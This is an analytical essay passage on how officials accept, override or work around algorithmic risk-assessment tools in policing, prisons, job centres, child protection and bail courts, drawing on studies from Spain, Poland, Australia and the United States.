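The figure is also a share of "cases", which could mean several things. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) describes two forms that police fill in, one to assess the risk and another to assess how it develops. An officer who has just met a woman may accept the software's risk level more readily than one who has followed her case for months, and a single rate for both forms would hide any such difference.

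Officers can change the level only upwards, so the override rate leaves out some of their disagreements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers think the level is too low in 50 of 1,000 cases and too high in 80. They raise it in the 50 cases but have to accept it in the other 80. The override rate is then 5 percent, although officers disagreed with the level in 13 percent of cases.

Like South Australia's one-way override, the power to raise the score guards against results that are too low. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) attributes that danger in VioGén to ambiguous questions and the timing of the questionnaire. But because officers can't lower a score, 95 percent isn't necessarily the share of cases in which they agreed with it.

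One finding suggests that heavy workloads lower the override rate. According to an extract from the Eticas audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk level in 5 percent of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. If so, some officers accept a level that they would have raised on a quieter day. Eticas cautions that its sample of victims and lawyers is not representative, so the finding is tentative and would need to be checked against police records.

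Outsiders can't easily check whether the tool is right, either. The government has not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and has refused to open the algorithm to outside audit, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Even with that data, outsiders couldn't always tell whether a rating was right. If a woman rated high-risk is not attacked, the tool may have overestimated her risk, or police protection may have prevented an attack.

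*Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) reports that the government has since announced significant updates to VioGén, so a rate from 2014 is weak evidence of how officers treat the revised system.

### Catalonia: agreement without a number

RisCanvi, an assessment protocol that includes software, estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend after release. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* says that justice professionals make the final decision on parole and don't have to agree with the algorithm, but that their evaluation seems to match the algorithm's "in the great majority of the cases".

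That phrase isn't an override rate, since it could describe 80 percent agreement or 99 percent. It also doesn't specify whether the professionals depart more often towards release or towards keeping someone in prison. A single percentage wouldn't distinguish the two either, though they have very different consequences for a prisoner.

Any future override rate will also need to account for cases without a valid score, because staff can agree or disagree only with a score that exists. RisCanvi assessments are valid for six months. Of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Many of these prisoners may not have been near parole, but staff making any decision about them had either an expired score or none.

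RisCanvi also keeps changing. Eticas audited it using data from 2015, but Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who defends the tool, told Euronews (2024) that the algorithm had changed substantially since then and that from 2016 it distinguished between types of reoffending. The audit firm Dribia, using justice ministry data from 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases". That is some reassurance about the scores, but a tool that treats groups alike can still be wrong about many individuals. The Catalan government planned another update in 2025, so any agreement rate measured before that update would need checking again.

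### Poland: 0.58 percent

Poland published much better figures. From May 2014 to June 2019, its job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. About a third were put in the third profile, for those with the least "employment potential", and had almost no access to regular programmes. The tool was a questionnaire with fixed scoring rules, not machine learning. Eight of its 24 answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview.

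Counsellors changed the software's choice in 0.58 percent of all profiling cases, according to a 2015 labour ministry document cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Later research gives the correction rate only as below 4 percent, so it may have risen over time.

The ministry also found that 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so counsellors evidently knew that they could. This is consistent with only 0.58 percent of profiles being changed. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and if each was profiled once, that rate would mean between one and two changes per counsellor.

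The ministry's regulation, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2014), required job centres to set the profile with the ministry's software but had no rule on overrides. The software and a ministry handbook governed those instead. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. She also saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system recorded every change. The handbook suggested changing the profile when a person's attitude didn't match his answers, which encouraged counsellors to look for dishonest applicants more than for errors in the formula.

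They also had little time. The average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to complete. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews lasted four minutes or less.

### Four explanations for the Polish rate

Counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles. They are unlikely to have caught every mistake, because the software would then have chosen correctly in at least 99.4 percent of cases, which is hard to believe of a four-minute questionnaire. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that the state audit office found problems in most of the job centres it inspected. Unemployed people had trouble understanding some questions, which could have put them in the wrong profile.

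It isn't even clear what a correct profile was. The ministry had tuned the formula to place about 60 percent of people in the middle profile and 20 percent in each of the other two, so the boundaries reflected how the ministry wanted to distribute its help as well as what each person needed.

Counsellors may instead have agreed with the result for their own reasons. They had entered two-thirds of the answers, so the profile already reflected much of their own judgement. A counsellor who judged a man unmotivated and ticked the matching answer had no reason to object when the software put him in the third profile. This agreement is real, but it isn't a second check, because any mistake in the counsellor's answers would carry over into the profile.

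Counsellors may also have deferred to the software, either because they trusted it more than themselves or because they never formed a view. Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias leads professionals using VioGén and RisCanvi to disregard their own judgement. This is plausible for Poland too, where 20 seconds a question left counsellors little time to form their own opinion. But a low override rate can't establish automation bias unless someone knows what the professionals would have decided without the tool.

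The last explanation is that disagreeing was too much trouble. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write that counsellors were reluctant partly because the written justification took time and exposed them to ministry scrutiny. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the main reason was that staff lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Lack of time and fear of scrutiny or repercussions would both raise the threshold in the override model.

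The two researchers returned to the subject in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), using interviews, documents and statistics. They found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override its results, and they point to policy and organisational causes. They also found staff working around the tool without openly correcting it, so the override rate understates how often counsellors departed from it. *How Context Matters*, which also draws on the Polish case, argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human cognition and neglected such causes.

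On this evidence, the burden of overriding explains Poland's low override rate better than the tool's accuracy does. The evidence can't show how much of the 99.4 percent each of the four explanations accounts for, and their shares probably varied from place to place. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer was the "ultimate decision-maker", while in others staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment.

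In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 44.6 percent said that profiling didn't help them direct support better, and 80.1 percent wanted the rules changed. These answers don't prove that staff were signing profiles they thought wrong, because 87.8 percent objected to the list of services attached to each profile. A counsellor could agree that a man was far from finding work and still think it absurd that his profile offered him almost nothing.

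Poland abolished the profiles in June 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against some of the provisions and the ministry's own evaluation was negative. Job centres can still use the questionnaire, with its scoring formula unchanged, but they no longer have to calculate a score. They can offer an unemployed person any form of help in the employment law.

### Two offices with the same 3 percent

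The rate also doesn't show whether the overrides did any good. Suppose an office has 1,000 cases, each with two possible outcomes, such as release or detention. The tool is wrong in 100 cases, and reviewers override it in 30 cases.

| Where the 30 overrides fall | Errors corrected | Right results spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on errors | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Half on errors | 15 | 15 | 100 |
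| At random | 3 | 27 | 124 |

The override rate is 3 percent in every row. In the first row, the reviewers correct almost a third of the tool's errors. In the last row, they override at random. Only 10 percent of the tool's results are errors, so 27 of the 30 overrides turn a right result into a wrong one, and the public would be better off if the reviewers approved everything.

More generally, let E be the number of errors the tool makes, n the number of overrides and h the number of overrides that hit an error. Each hit removes an error and each miss adds one, so:

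errors left = E − h + (n − h) = E + n − 2h

Reviewers improve on the tool only if more than half of their overrides are right. The override rate measures only how often they override the tool. To find out how many overrides were right, someone has to judge each one, as studies of override quality try to do.

The override rate does limit how many errors reviewers can have corrected. With 30 overrides, they can't have corrected more than 30 of the 100 errors. If the rate is very low, overrides can't be correcting most of a tool's mistakes unless the tool makes very few. The same limit applies when there are three possible outcomes, as in Poland, but an override can then also replace one wrong profile with another.

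### How could an agency tell agreement from deference?

The most direct way to find out what a low override rate shows is to ask reviewers for their own decision before they see the score. Suppose two offices each override 30 of 1,000 recommendations. In the first, the reviewers' initial decisions differ from the tool's in only 35 cases, so the low rate mostly reflects agreement. In the second, they differ in 200 cases, and in 170 of those the reviewers give up their first opinion or at least don't act on it.

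Asking reviewers a second question privately, after the score appears, would explain those 170 cases. Perhaps in 90 the reviewer has changed her mind, and in the other 80 she still thinks the tool is wrong but has accepted its recommendation. Those 80 would suggest that overriding is burdensome or that reviewers fear blame. Supervisors mustn't see the answers, or reviewers will have the same reason as before to hide their disagreement.

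The 90 changes of mind aren't necessarily failures, because a reviewer may have learned something from the score and the tool may have been right. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of influence with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Its participants included members of the public recruited online, students and practitioners in relevant fields, and professionals who work with the tool. They predicted whether people released from prison would commit a new crime and return to prison.

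Predictions were systematically more accurate with the algorithm's support than without it, according to the study's 2022 preprint. Following a score can therefore be sensible, and an agency that counted every change of mind as automation bias would sometimes be wrong. But the participants were making predictions, not parole decisions, so the experiment is much better evidence of how a score affects people's judgement than of how a form, a supervisor or fear of bad publicity affects their willingness to act on that judgement.

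Asking reviewers to write down an opinion first may make them defend it more stubbornly. An agency could limit the problem by asking only in a random sample of cases and comparing the final decisions with those in the rest.

Seeded errors test whether reviewers notice mistakes. The agency takes closed cases, alters some of the recommendations so that they are clearly wrong, and mixes them with unaltered ones. A reviewer who rejects 80 of 100 altered recommendations and 5 of 100 unaltered ones is checking them. A reviewer who rejects 5 of each does no better than chance at telling them apart. The unaltered cases are needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

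The result depends heavily on which errors the agency plants. A missing conviction is easier to spot than a misleading answer to a vague question. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also look harder than they would on a busy afternoon. If a reviewer misses an error, the test doesn't show why. The agency also has to keep altered results out of live cases, because a woman who needs protection could otherwise lose it.

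Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky, requires only records that include the underlying scores. An attentive officer would have most reason to raise the risk level when a score falls just below VioGén's medium cut-off, where a small error in the answers could deny someone protection. If officers raised levels no more often there than far below the cut-off, their overrides would seem to have little to do with how close the score was to it. The comparison can show that a cut-off changes decisions, but not whether reviewers trusted it or found it troublesome to override.

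The best way to test whether the burden of overriding deters reviewers is to change the override rules. If overrides rise from 1 to 6 percent when an agency stops requiring a typed justification, and the tool and cases stay the same, the requirement was deterring many overrides. Kentucky's judges had no such paperwork and overruled recommendations far more often than Polish counsellors, but the two groups differ in too many other ways to show the effect of the paperwork. A better comparison would be between offices randomly assigned to require a justification or not, which the Home Office could make with IPIC.

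Spain could learn something similar by letting officers record that they think a risk level is too high, without reducing the woman's protection. That would reveal the disagreements that the present rule hides, at no risk to her. But if the police introduced this change together with a new formula, a jump in recorded disagreement could mean either that officers felt freer to object or that the new formula was worse.

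## Where does discretion go when the outcome is fixed?

Some Polish counsellors worked around their profiling tool instead of correcting its results, so their disagreement never appeared in the override rate. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin have argued that predictive technologies can push discretion into less visible parts of an organisation. An official who can't easily change a result may change the answers behind it, or fill in the form and then decide as she would have without it. The people who choose the questions, weights and cut-offs never see the individual cases, but they gain influence over thousands of them.

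### Changing the answers

In interviews for *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), staff at a child welfare agency in the United States described changing answers on the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), a scored questionnaire. The subsidy for a child's guardian depends on the mental health needs that the caseworker records, and some caseworkers exaggerated those needs to raise the subsidy.

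Caseworkers had understandable reasons for raising the payment to foster parents. Good foster homes were scarce, caseworkers thought the basic rate was too low, and a child whose placement broke down would have to move again. They also said that foster parents routinely exaggerated children's behaviour to get more money. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise the payment without attracting attention.

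Interviews like these are good evidence of why people adjust answers, but not of how often. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) cites earlier research in which caseworkers often adjusted inputs to serve their needs, but that doesn't establish a rate either. Saxena and Sage (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, took a risk form that more than 30 American states have adopted and compared its scores with case notes by the workers who filled it in. The scores didn't match what the workers wrote about the families' risk. Some workers may have adjusted their answers, but others may have rushed the form or found no question that covered what worried them.

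South Australia's child protection form shows why an official might prefer to change an answer. In the earlier example, a family scored 5 for neglect and counted as high-risk partly because a former partner had once assaulted the mother. The caseworker has no power to lower the level. But if she left the question about past family violence unticked, the total would fall to 4, the level would drop to moderate and the recommendation would change to closing the case. She wouldn't need a supervisor's approval, because the records would show no departure from the recommendation.

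The override-threshold model can include this option. Let a be the burden of adjusting an answer, including the risk of discovery, and let K be the caseworker's loss if the adjusted result proves wrong. She prefers adjusting the answer to following the recommendation if:

q > (K + a) / (L + K)

With the earlier values of 5 for L, 10 for M and 2 for c, the caseworker overrides only if she is more than 80 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong. A failed adjustment looks like the tool's mistake rather than hers, so K might be only 5. If a is 1, she adjusts if she is more than 60 percent sure. If she is 70 percent sure, she would therefore follow the recommendation when her only alternative is an override, but would change an answer if she could.

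These numbers are invented, and many professionals would refuse to falsify a record whatever the incentive. The risk of discovery also varies between questions. A supervisor can look up a child's age in seconds, but can't easily tell whether a father's drinking counts as a current problem. If the model is roughly right, stricter override rules will lead some reviewers who disagree with a score to adjust the answers that are hardest to check.

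When a tool takes its inputs from existing records, as Allegheny County's does, a call screener can't adjust them while handling a call, but the score still depends on human judgement. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* points out that potentially biased discretionary decisions influence those records, so the screener may receive a caseworker's doubtful decision from three years ago as a fact about the family.

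### Filling in the form and ignoring it

Caseworkers in Queensland worked with several Structured Decision Making tools, from the same family as South Australia's form. *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (Gillingham and Humphreys, 2009) is an ethnographic study of how staff used four of these tools when taking and investigating reports. Staff did not use them as the designers intended. The tools also tended to make it harder for staff to develop expertise, which is worrying if the agency relies on experienced staff to notice a bad result.

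Gillingham (2009) looked more closely at one of the four, the Family Risk Evaluation Tool. Practitioners saw it as "just another form to fill in" and did not use it to help them decide, so it failed to direct services to the children who most needed them. A blog post, *why are changes made in child protection* (2014), quotes Gillingham as finding that the tools had "no discernible impact" on consistency, one of the department's main reasons for having them. Ethnography is much better suited to showing how staff treat a form than to measuring consistency across thousands of decisions, so the finding about how practitioners treated the tool is the stronger one.

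An auditor could easily miss this kind of avoidance. If the caseworker decides first and completes the form afterwards, the file still contains everything the procedure requires. When the form's result matches her decision, the form appears to have guided it.

Staff who are free to ignore a tool don't necessarily correct its faults. *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment* examined Queensland's records of children investigated in 2018 and found that practitioners' discretion did not offset the racial bias in the form. The department appears to have since dropped the form, as the Queensland Government's *Structured Decision Making* (2025) policy lists a safety assessment and two assessments of strengths and needs, but no family risk assessment.

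Sometimes staff avoid a form because it doesn't suit their work. In the English and Welsh study by Broadhurst and colleagues, a student social worker on a team for disabled children complained that the standard assessment was "built around child protection". Its longest part dealt with parenting capacity, which could offend parents who had asked for help with a disabled child. He moved further from the template as he worked through the assessment, and his colleagues shared his resistance. The form produced no risk score, but the case shows that avoiding a form can be reasonable when it doesn't fit the work.

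### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool

*Ghosting the Machine*, by Dasha Pruss, examines judges who almost completely ignored a risk tool. Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020 to help judges find candidates for alternatives to standard sentences. It is a points-based checklist rather than a machine-learning model. A defendant under 21 gets 5 points, for example, and one over 49 gets none. The total runs from 0 to 18 and places the defendant in a low, typical or high category.

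The judge sees neither the total nor the category. If the defendant is classified as low-risk or high-risk, the sentencing form is marked "Additional Information", a recommendation to order a report on the person's background. Otherwise it is marked "NA". Promising candidates for leniency therefore get the same label as people rated likely to reoffend.

Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Two judges said they regularly consulted the tool, but neither could remember a case where it had affected the decision to order a report. One judge didn't believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

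Her explanation is mainly organisational:

- Judges had settled habits about background reports. Some ordered them in every trial case and others almost never, and none wanted to change.
- The commission had removed the most controversial parts of the tool, including the scores, after years of opposition. What remained told judges very little.
- Information reached judges badly. The pandemic disrupted the commission's training, and several judges didn't know where on the form to look.

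Distrust of algorithms was one reason judges ignored the tool, though probably a smaller one. About half the judges worried that a formula would not account for a defendant's humanity. Yet a narrow majority supported using risk assessment somewhere in the justice system, and some who ignored this tool were enthusiastic about a more detailed one that their county used.

Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached took part, but those who did were probably more interested in risk assessment than their colleagues, so the sample may understate how many ignored it. Pruss also discloses that she has campaigned against this kind of technology. However, the commission's own analysis supports her main finding, because it found no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool arrived.

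Ignoring the tool could also be kinder, because a report could take 60 days or longer and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might wait for it in jail. One judge refused to keep people in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

Pennsylvania's judges could easily ignore the tool because nothing happened if they did. They didn't have to override a default or persuade a supervisor. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what officials do when the result is binding, as in Australia, where they can't avoid the tool and can adjust only the answers they enter.

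### How call screeners use a score they doubt

Screeners in Allegheny County have information they can weigh against the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) says the county wanted the tool to help when a caller's account was incomplete. A screener who hears a detailed and reassuring account may reasonably give the score less weight. According to *Ghosting the Machine*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that screeners reduced the algorithm's racial disparity by making "holistic risk assessments" and adjusting for its limitations. Others can see this adjustment, unlike an altered answer, because it takes place in the final decision.

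A score can also influence reviewers without making them follow it. In the field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025), a child protection team could see the algorithm's score only for randomly selected families. Workers recorded that they used the tool, but access to it did not lead them to select more high-scoring families or fewer low-scoring ones for investigation. Someone comparing scores with decisions might conclude that they had ignored the scores, as the Queensland workers did.

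But with the tool available, the teams talked more about matters that complemented its inputs. The experiment also found less harm to children, so the tool seems to have been useful even though decisions didn't follow the score. One plausible explanation is that the score covered the family's history quickly and left more time to discuss what the data lacked. Queensland's form and this tool may look equally irrelevant in a table of decisions, but staff in Queensland treated the form as paperwork, while this tool changed what the teams discussed.

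### From the counter to the design office

While front-line staff find ways around a procedure, somebody else is writing it. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how computers changed who makes policy in large Dutch agencies. They started from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of street-level bureaucrats, officials who deal with citizens directly and whose individual decisions add up to the policy people actually experience. Student grants passed through three stages:

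| Stage | Role of the computer | Who handled a student's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Supports officials and stores records | An official judged the student's ability and need |
| Screen-level | Leads the assessment | By the early 1980s, an official mostly accepted or rejected the computer's proposal, and later only entered forms |
| System-level | Decides, and exchanges data with other agencies | Nobody, unless the student objected |

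Officials sometimes used their old discretion badly. They might give a girl a smaller grant because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Fixed rules removed those judgements, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research that found that the legal quality of decisions improved markedly when expert systems fully supported them.

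Fixed rules also removed judgements that helped people. A Dutch driver who could prove that a speed sign had been missing used to have a chance of a smaller fine. After the Netherlands moved traffic fines into an automated administrative system in 1990, the law no longer allowed the reduction.

Under this system, the designers have a kind of discretion. They decide how to define vague terms and turn a statute into decision trees, and each choice applies to everybody. For example, the student grant system applied a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A grant officer who misread the rules would have affected only the students she dealt with. But a court that corrects the software can correct every later case at once.

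Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) kept the central claim in a later account, that discretion has shifted to those who program the decision process. The Queensland and CANS findings that front-line staff kept some discretion need not contradict this, because Bovens and Zouridis had limited their claim to "decision-making factories" that handle large numbers of cases under a legal framework. They left open whether it would extend to teaching, nursing or policing. They expected automation to go furthest where the law has an if/then structure. Child protection law requires officials to weigh a child's interests, which is much harder to turn into such rules.

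Officials' discretion also depends on who supplies the data. Speed cameras recorded number plates and students increasingly entered their own details, so no official could alter the answers. An Australian aged care assessor also works under if/then funding rules, but she still has to judge how well someone copes at home. Her agency has moved the choice of funding level to the designers, while she keeps discretion over how to describe the person.

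Discretion can also move to another official. Pruss found that probation officers in Pennsylvania had broad discretion in preparing background reports, and in one county they also recommended a sentence. A judge who relied on such a report would be taking advice from someone whose judgement the risk tool had not standardised.

Designers can be more accountable than front-line officials if they work in public. Pennsylvania's commission received more than 100 public comments on its tool between 2017 and 2019, nearly all hostile. In response, it changed the outcome the tool predicts from a new arrest to a new conviction, because critics argued that arrests reflect racial profiling. It also followed an outside review's advice to raise the high-risk cut-off and drop a separate scale for violent crime. Few defendants could get a judge to explain a private view of risk in such detail. Judges found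 the compromise tool useless, but the public could see who had made the choices and object before they took effect.

### Who pays for an adjusted answer?

In a single case that the procedure fits badly, changing an answer may be the best thing an official can do. The 84-year-old woman whose daughter was about to move away would get a more suitable level of funding if the assessor recorded that she already lacked help, which would be false that day but true within weeks. It is hard to blame an assessor for doing this after the department has taken away her power to override the result.

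However, the agency would learn nothing from an adjusted answer, because the case would look like an ordinary one that the formula handled well. An auditor who counted overrides would find none.

Adjusted answers can also distort the next version of the tool, even when the officials who adjust them are right. Suppose an agency has records on 1,000 families, 400 with past domestic violence. Of those 400, 80 (20 percent) are later reported again, compared with 60 (10 percent) of the other 600. Caseworkers correctly sense that 100 of the 400 are fairly safe and leave the violence question unticked for them. Only 5 of those 100 are reported again.

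| | Families | Later reports | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records: violence | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Accurate records: no violence | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Adjusted records: violence ticked | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| Adjusted records: violence unticked | 700 | 65 | 9.3% |

Past violence now seems to multiply the risk by 2.7 instead of 2. If the developers give it more points in the next version, mothers who were once assaulted will score higher. This will most hurt those whose caseworkers answer the question about violence truthfully. If caseworkers had instead left violence off the records of 100 families at random, it would look less important than it is. The developers couldn't tell from the scores alone which had happened.

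Adjusting answers also benefits families unevenly. In the CANS interviews, new caseworkers had to learn the technique from colleagues, so a child's guardian could receive less because the caseworker was new or unusually scrupulous. Two families in the same position would then get different results, without knowing why, from a procedure the agency had adopted partly to treat them alike.

An agency can look for adjusted answers by plotting how many families get each score. If many families score 4, very few score 5 and the counts otherwise change smoothly, staff may be keeping totals below a cut-off at 5. The plot wouldn't show which answers were false, and the agency would have to rule out innocent causes, such as two questions whose answers tend to go together. Stricter checks alone would also block the only remedy for people whom the form fits badly. Letting staff override the result openly,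 with a reason, would give them less cause to alter answers.

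## Do human overrides make decisions better or worse?

Letting staff openly override a tool's recommendations helps only if their decisions are better than those recommendations. This is hard to check because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids this problem, and its results strongly support narrowing discretion.

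### How to compare a judge with a tool

One study examined bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020, covering 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The city uses a points-based checklist that gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only for people who score 6 on the second. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They released 54 percent of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing, for an overall override rate of 18 percent.

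Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, because counting misconduct alone would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more people and so take more risks. If a judge releases 85 of every 100 defendants, they ask what would have happened if the court had released the 85 with the lowest scores. A judge can therefore do better or worse than the tool only by choosing different people to release, not by preferring a different cut-off.

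Some of those 85 people were actually in jail, so their behaviour has to be estimated. The court helped by assigning judges more or less at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, but some released nearly all of them and others were much stricter. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Take everyone whose score is at or below a given cut-off.
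2. For each judge, plot the share of these people she released against the share of those released who then missed court or were arrested again.
3. Draw a line through the judges' points and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. Its height there estimates the misconduct rate if the court had released everyone in the group.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, and compare each judge's actual misconduct rate with the estimate at her release rate.

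The line reaches 14.7 percent for all defendants and 13.8 percent for those the tool recommended releasing. At the lower cut-offs, at least one judge usually released everybody, so the line doesn't have to extend far beyond the data.

### Most judges chose worse than the tool

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. The misconduct rate among people the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had made the decisions at the same release rates. Nearly 70 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that figure is less certain.

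They calculate that following the tool's ranking would have prevented about 300 pretrial offences a year without jailing more people. They also point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9 to 14.7 percent. This shows how poorly the judges chose whom to detain, but total misconduct would still have risen. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, so about 13 of every 100 people arrested were released and then committed misconduct. Releasing everyone would raise that to about 15.

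The main finding holds up under different assumptions. When the method relies less on extrapolation, at least 87 percent of judges still do worse than the tool. Results are similar when only violent arrests count as misconduct, or when each kind of misconduct is weighted by its social cost. Ninety-five percent of judges do worse than a machine-learning model trained on the same inputs.

By the city's legal standard, the court would have made better choices about whom to release if judges had been required to follow the tool's ranking. Australia's health department defended its binding formula mainly as a way to treat people equally, but in the court's case there is direct evidence that overrides made decisions less accurate.

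### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 percent of judges outperformed the tool, so a ban on overrides would prevent their corrections as well as other judges' mistakes. To see what set them apart, Angelova and colleagues put judges who were at least 90 percent likely to be worse than the tool in one group and the rest in another. The misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the tool's in the first group and 1.5 points below it in the second. Judges who did well in the first half of the period also tended to do well in the second half, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

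Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for people with similar scores and records. They differed in how they used private information, meaning facts that a judge has but the tool doesn't use:

- Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact said much about misconduct. They were more likely than the better judges to release people with aggravating factors on file, which did predict it.
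- Weaker judges set money bail more often. Better judges more often required supervision or set conditions about drugs and alcohol.
- When a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, it sometimes affected her later decisions about unrelated defendants. Weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while better judges' rate barely changed.

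In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, and less to race.

A court would struggle to identify its better judges in advance. Experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict which judges were better, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to use in deciding who should keep the power to override. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will suit every group of officials.

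### When the screen showed the wrong score

The bail tool worked as its designers intended, but in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied what staff did when a tool malfunctioned. During the first 17 months of Allegheny County's child protection tool, a fault in its database queries made it read some facts about families as zero. A family's score could therefore leave out part of a long history of contact with the agency.

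De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the score staff saw. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but the rest were wrong enough to create a test that no agency could ethically have run on purpose. The researchers excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 to analyse.

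The software marked the highest-scoring reports for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. Staff investigated 66 percent of all marked reports, but only 57 percent of those the software had marked by mistake because of the fault. The difference is modest, but it suggests that some staff noticed something wrong and got approval to dismiss the report.

Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. When a family should have been marked for investigation but had a displayed score more than 12 points too low, staff investigated about as often as they did for families who were correctly marked.

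The outcomes after investigation also support the screeners' choices. In the same 11-to-15 band, the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. But there is no such information about the families whose reports staff dismissed. An offer of services also reflects another official's judgement and does not prove that a child was in danger.

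The recalculated scores are also imperfect, because an investigation can add facts to a family's record and so raise the score calculated later. This would overstate how well screeners spotted scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the database fault.

They suggest that screeners did well partly because they had information besides the score. Screeners heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. If the software counted no earlier cases and the records listed three, a screener who looked would have good reason to doubt the score. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New recruits who have always had a score may be less used to reading the records themselves.

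The tool displayed only the score, not the facts behind it. A list of those facts might have exposed the fault sooner, because a screener would have seen a zero where she expected a three. But the list might also have seemed so complete that she never opened the records. The study can't settle this because the county never tried displaying the facts.

### A randomised trial of a bail tool

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers showed court commissioners the output of the Public Safety Assessment, the same tool New Jersey uses, in a random half of first hearings. The output included scores and a recommendation that a framework derived from them. The commissioners, whom the researchers call judges, weren't required to follow the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

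The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found that the tool had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. It also found hints that the tool led to fewer unnecessarily harsh decisions for women and stricter decisions for men it rated as risky.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, later analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. Their counts give the following shares:

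| | Official didn't see the tool | Official saw the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Official required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Official's decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |

Seeing the recommendation moved officials' decisions slightly closer to it but did not make them noticeably harsher overall. Officials still departed from it in almost a quarter of cases, mostly by releasing people without cash bail.

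The trial has the same problem of unseen outcomes, but randomisation makes it simpler to solve because both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. Suppose there are 800 such people in every 1,000, and officials release 600 of them without cash bail when they don't have the tool and 620 when they do. The number who have to post cash unnecessarily then falls from 200 to 180. If the true number were 700, the fall would still be 20, so the researchers can measure the change in these errors without knowing how many people would stay out of trouble.

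Ben-Michael and colleagues found that officials with the tool made about as many mistakes as those without it. They also found no significant difference when they looked separately at men, women, white people and non-white people, so the hints of a difference between men and women in the first analysis should be treated cautiously. Nor did they find a clear sign that officials who saw a recommendation were good at recognising when it was wrong.

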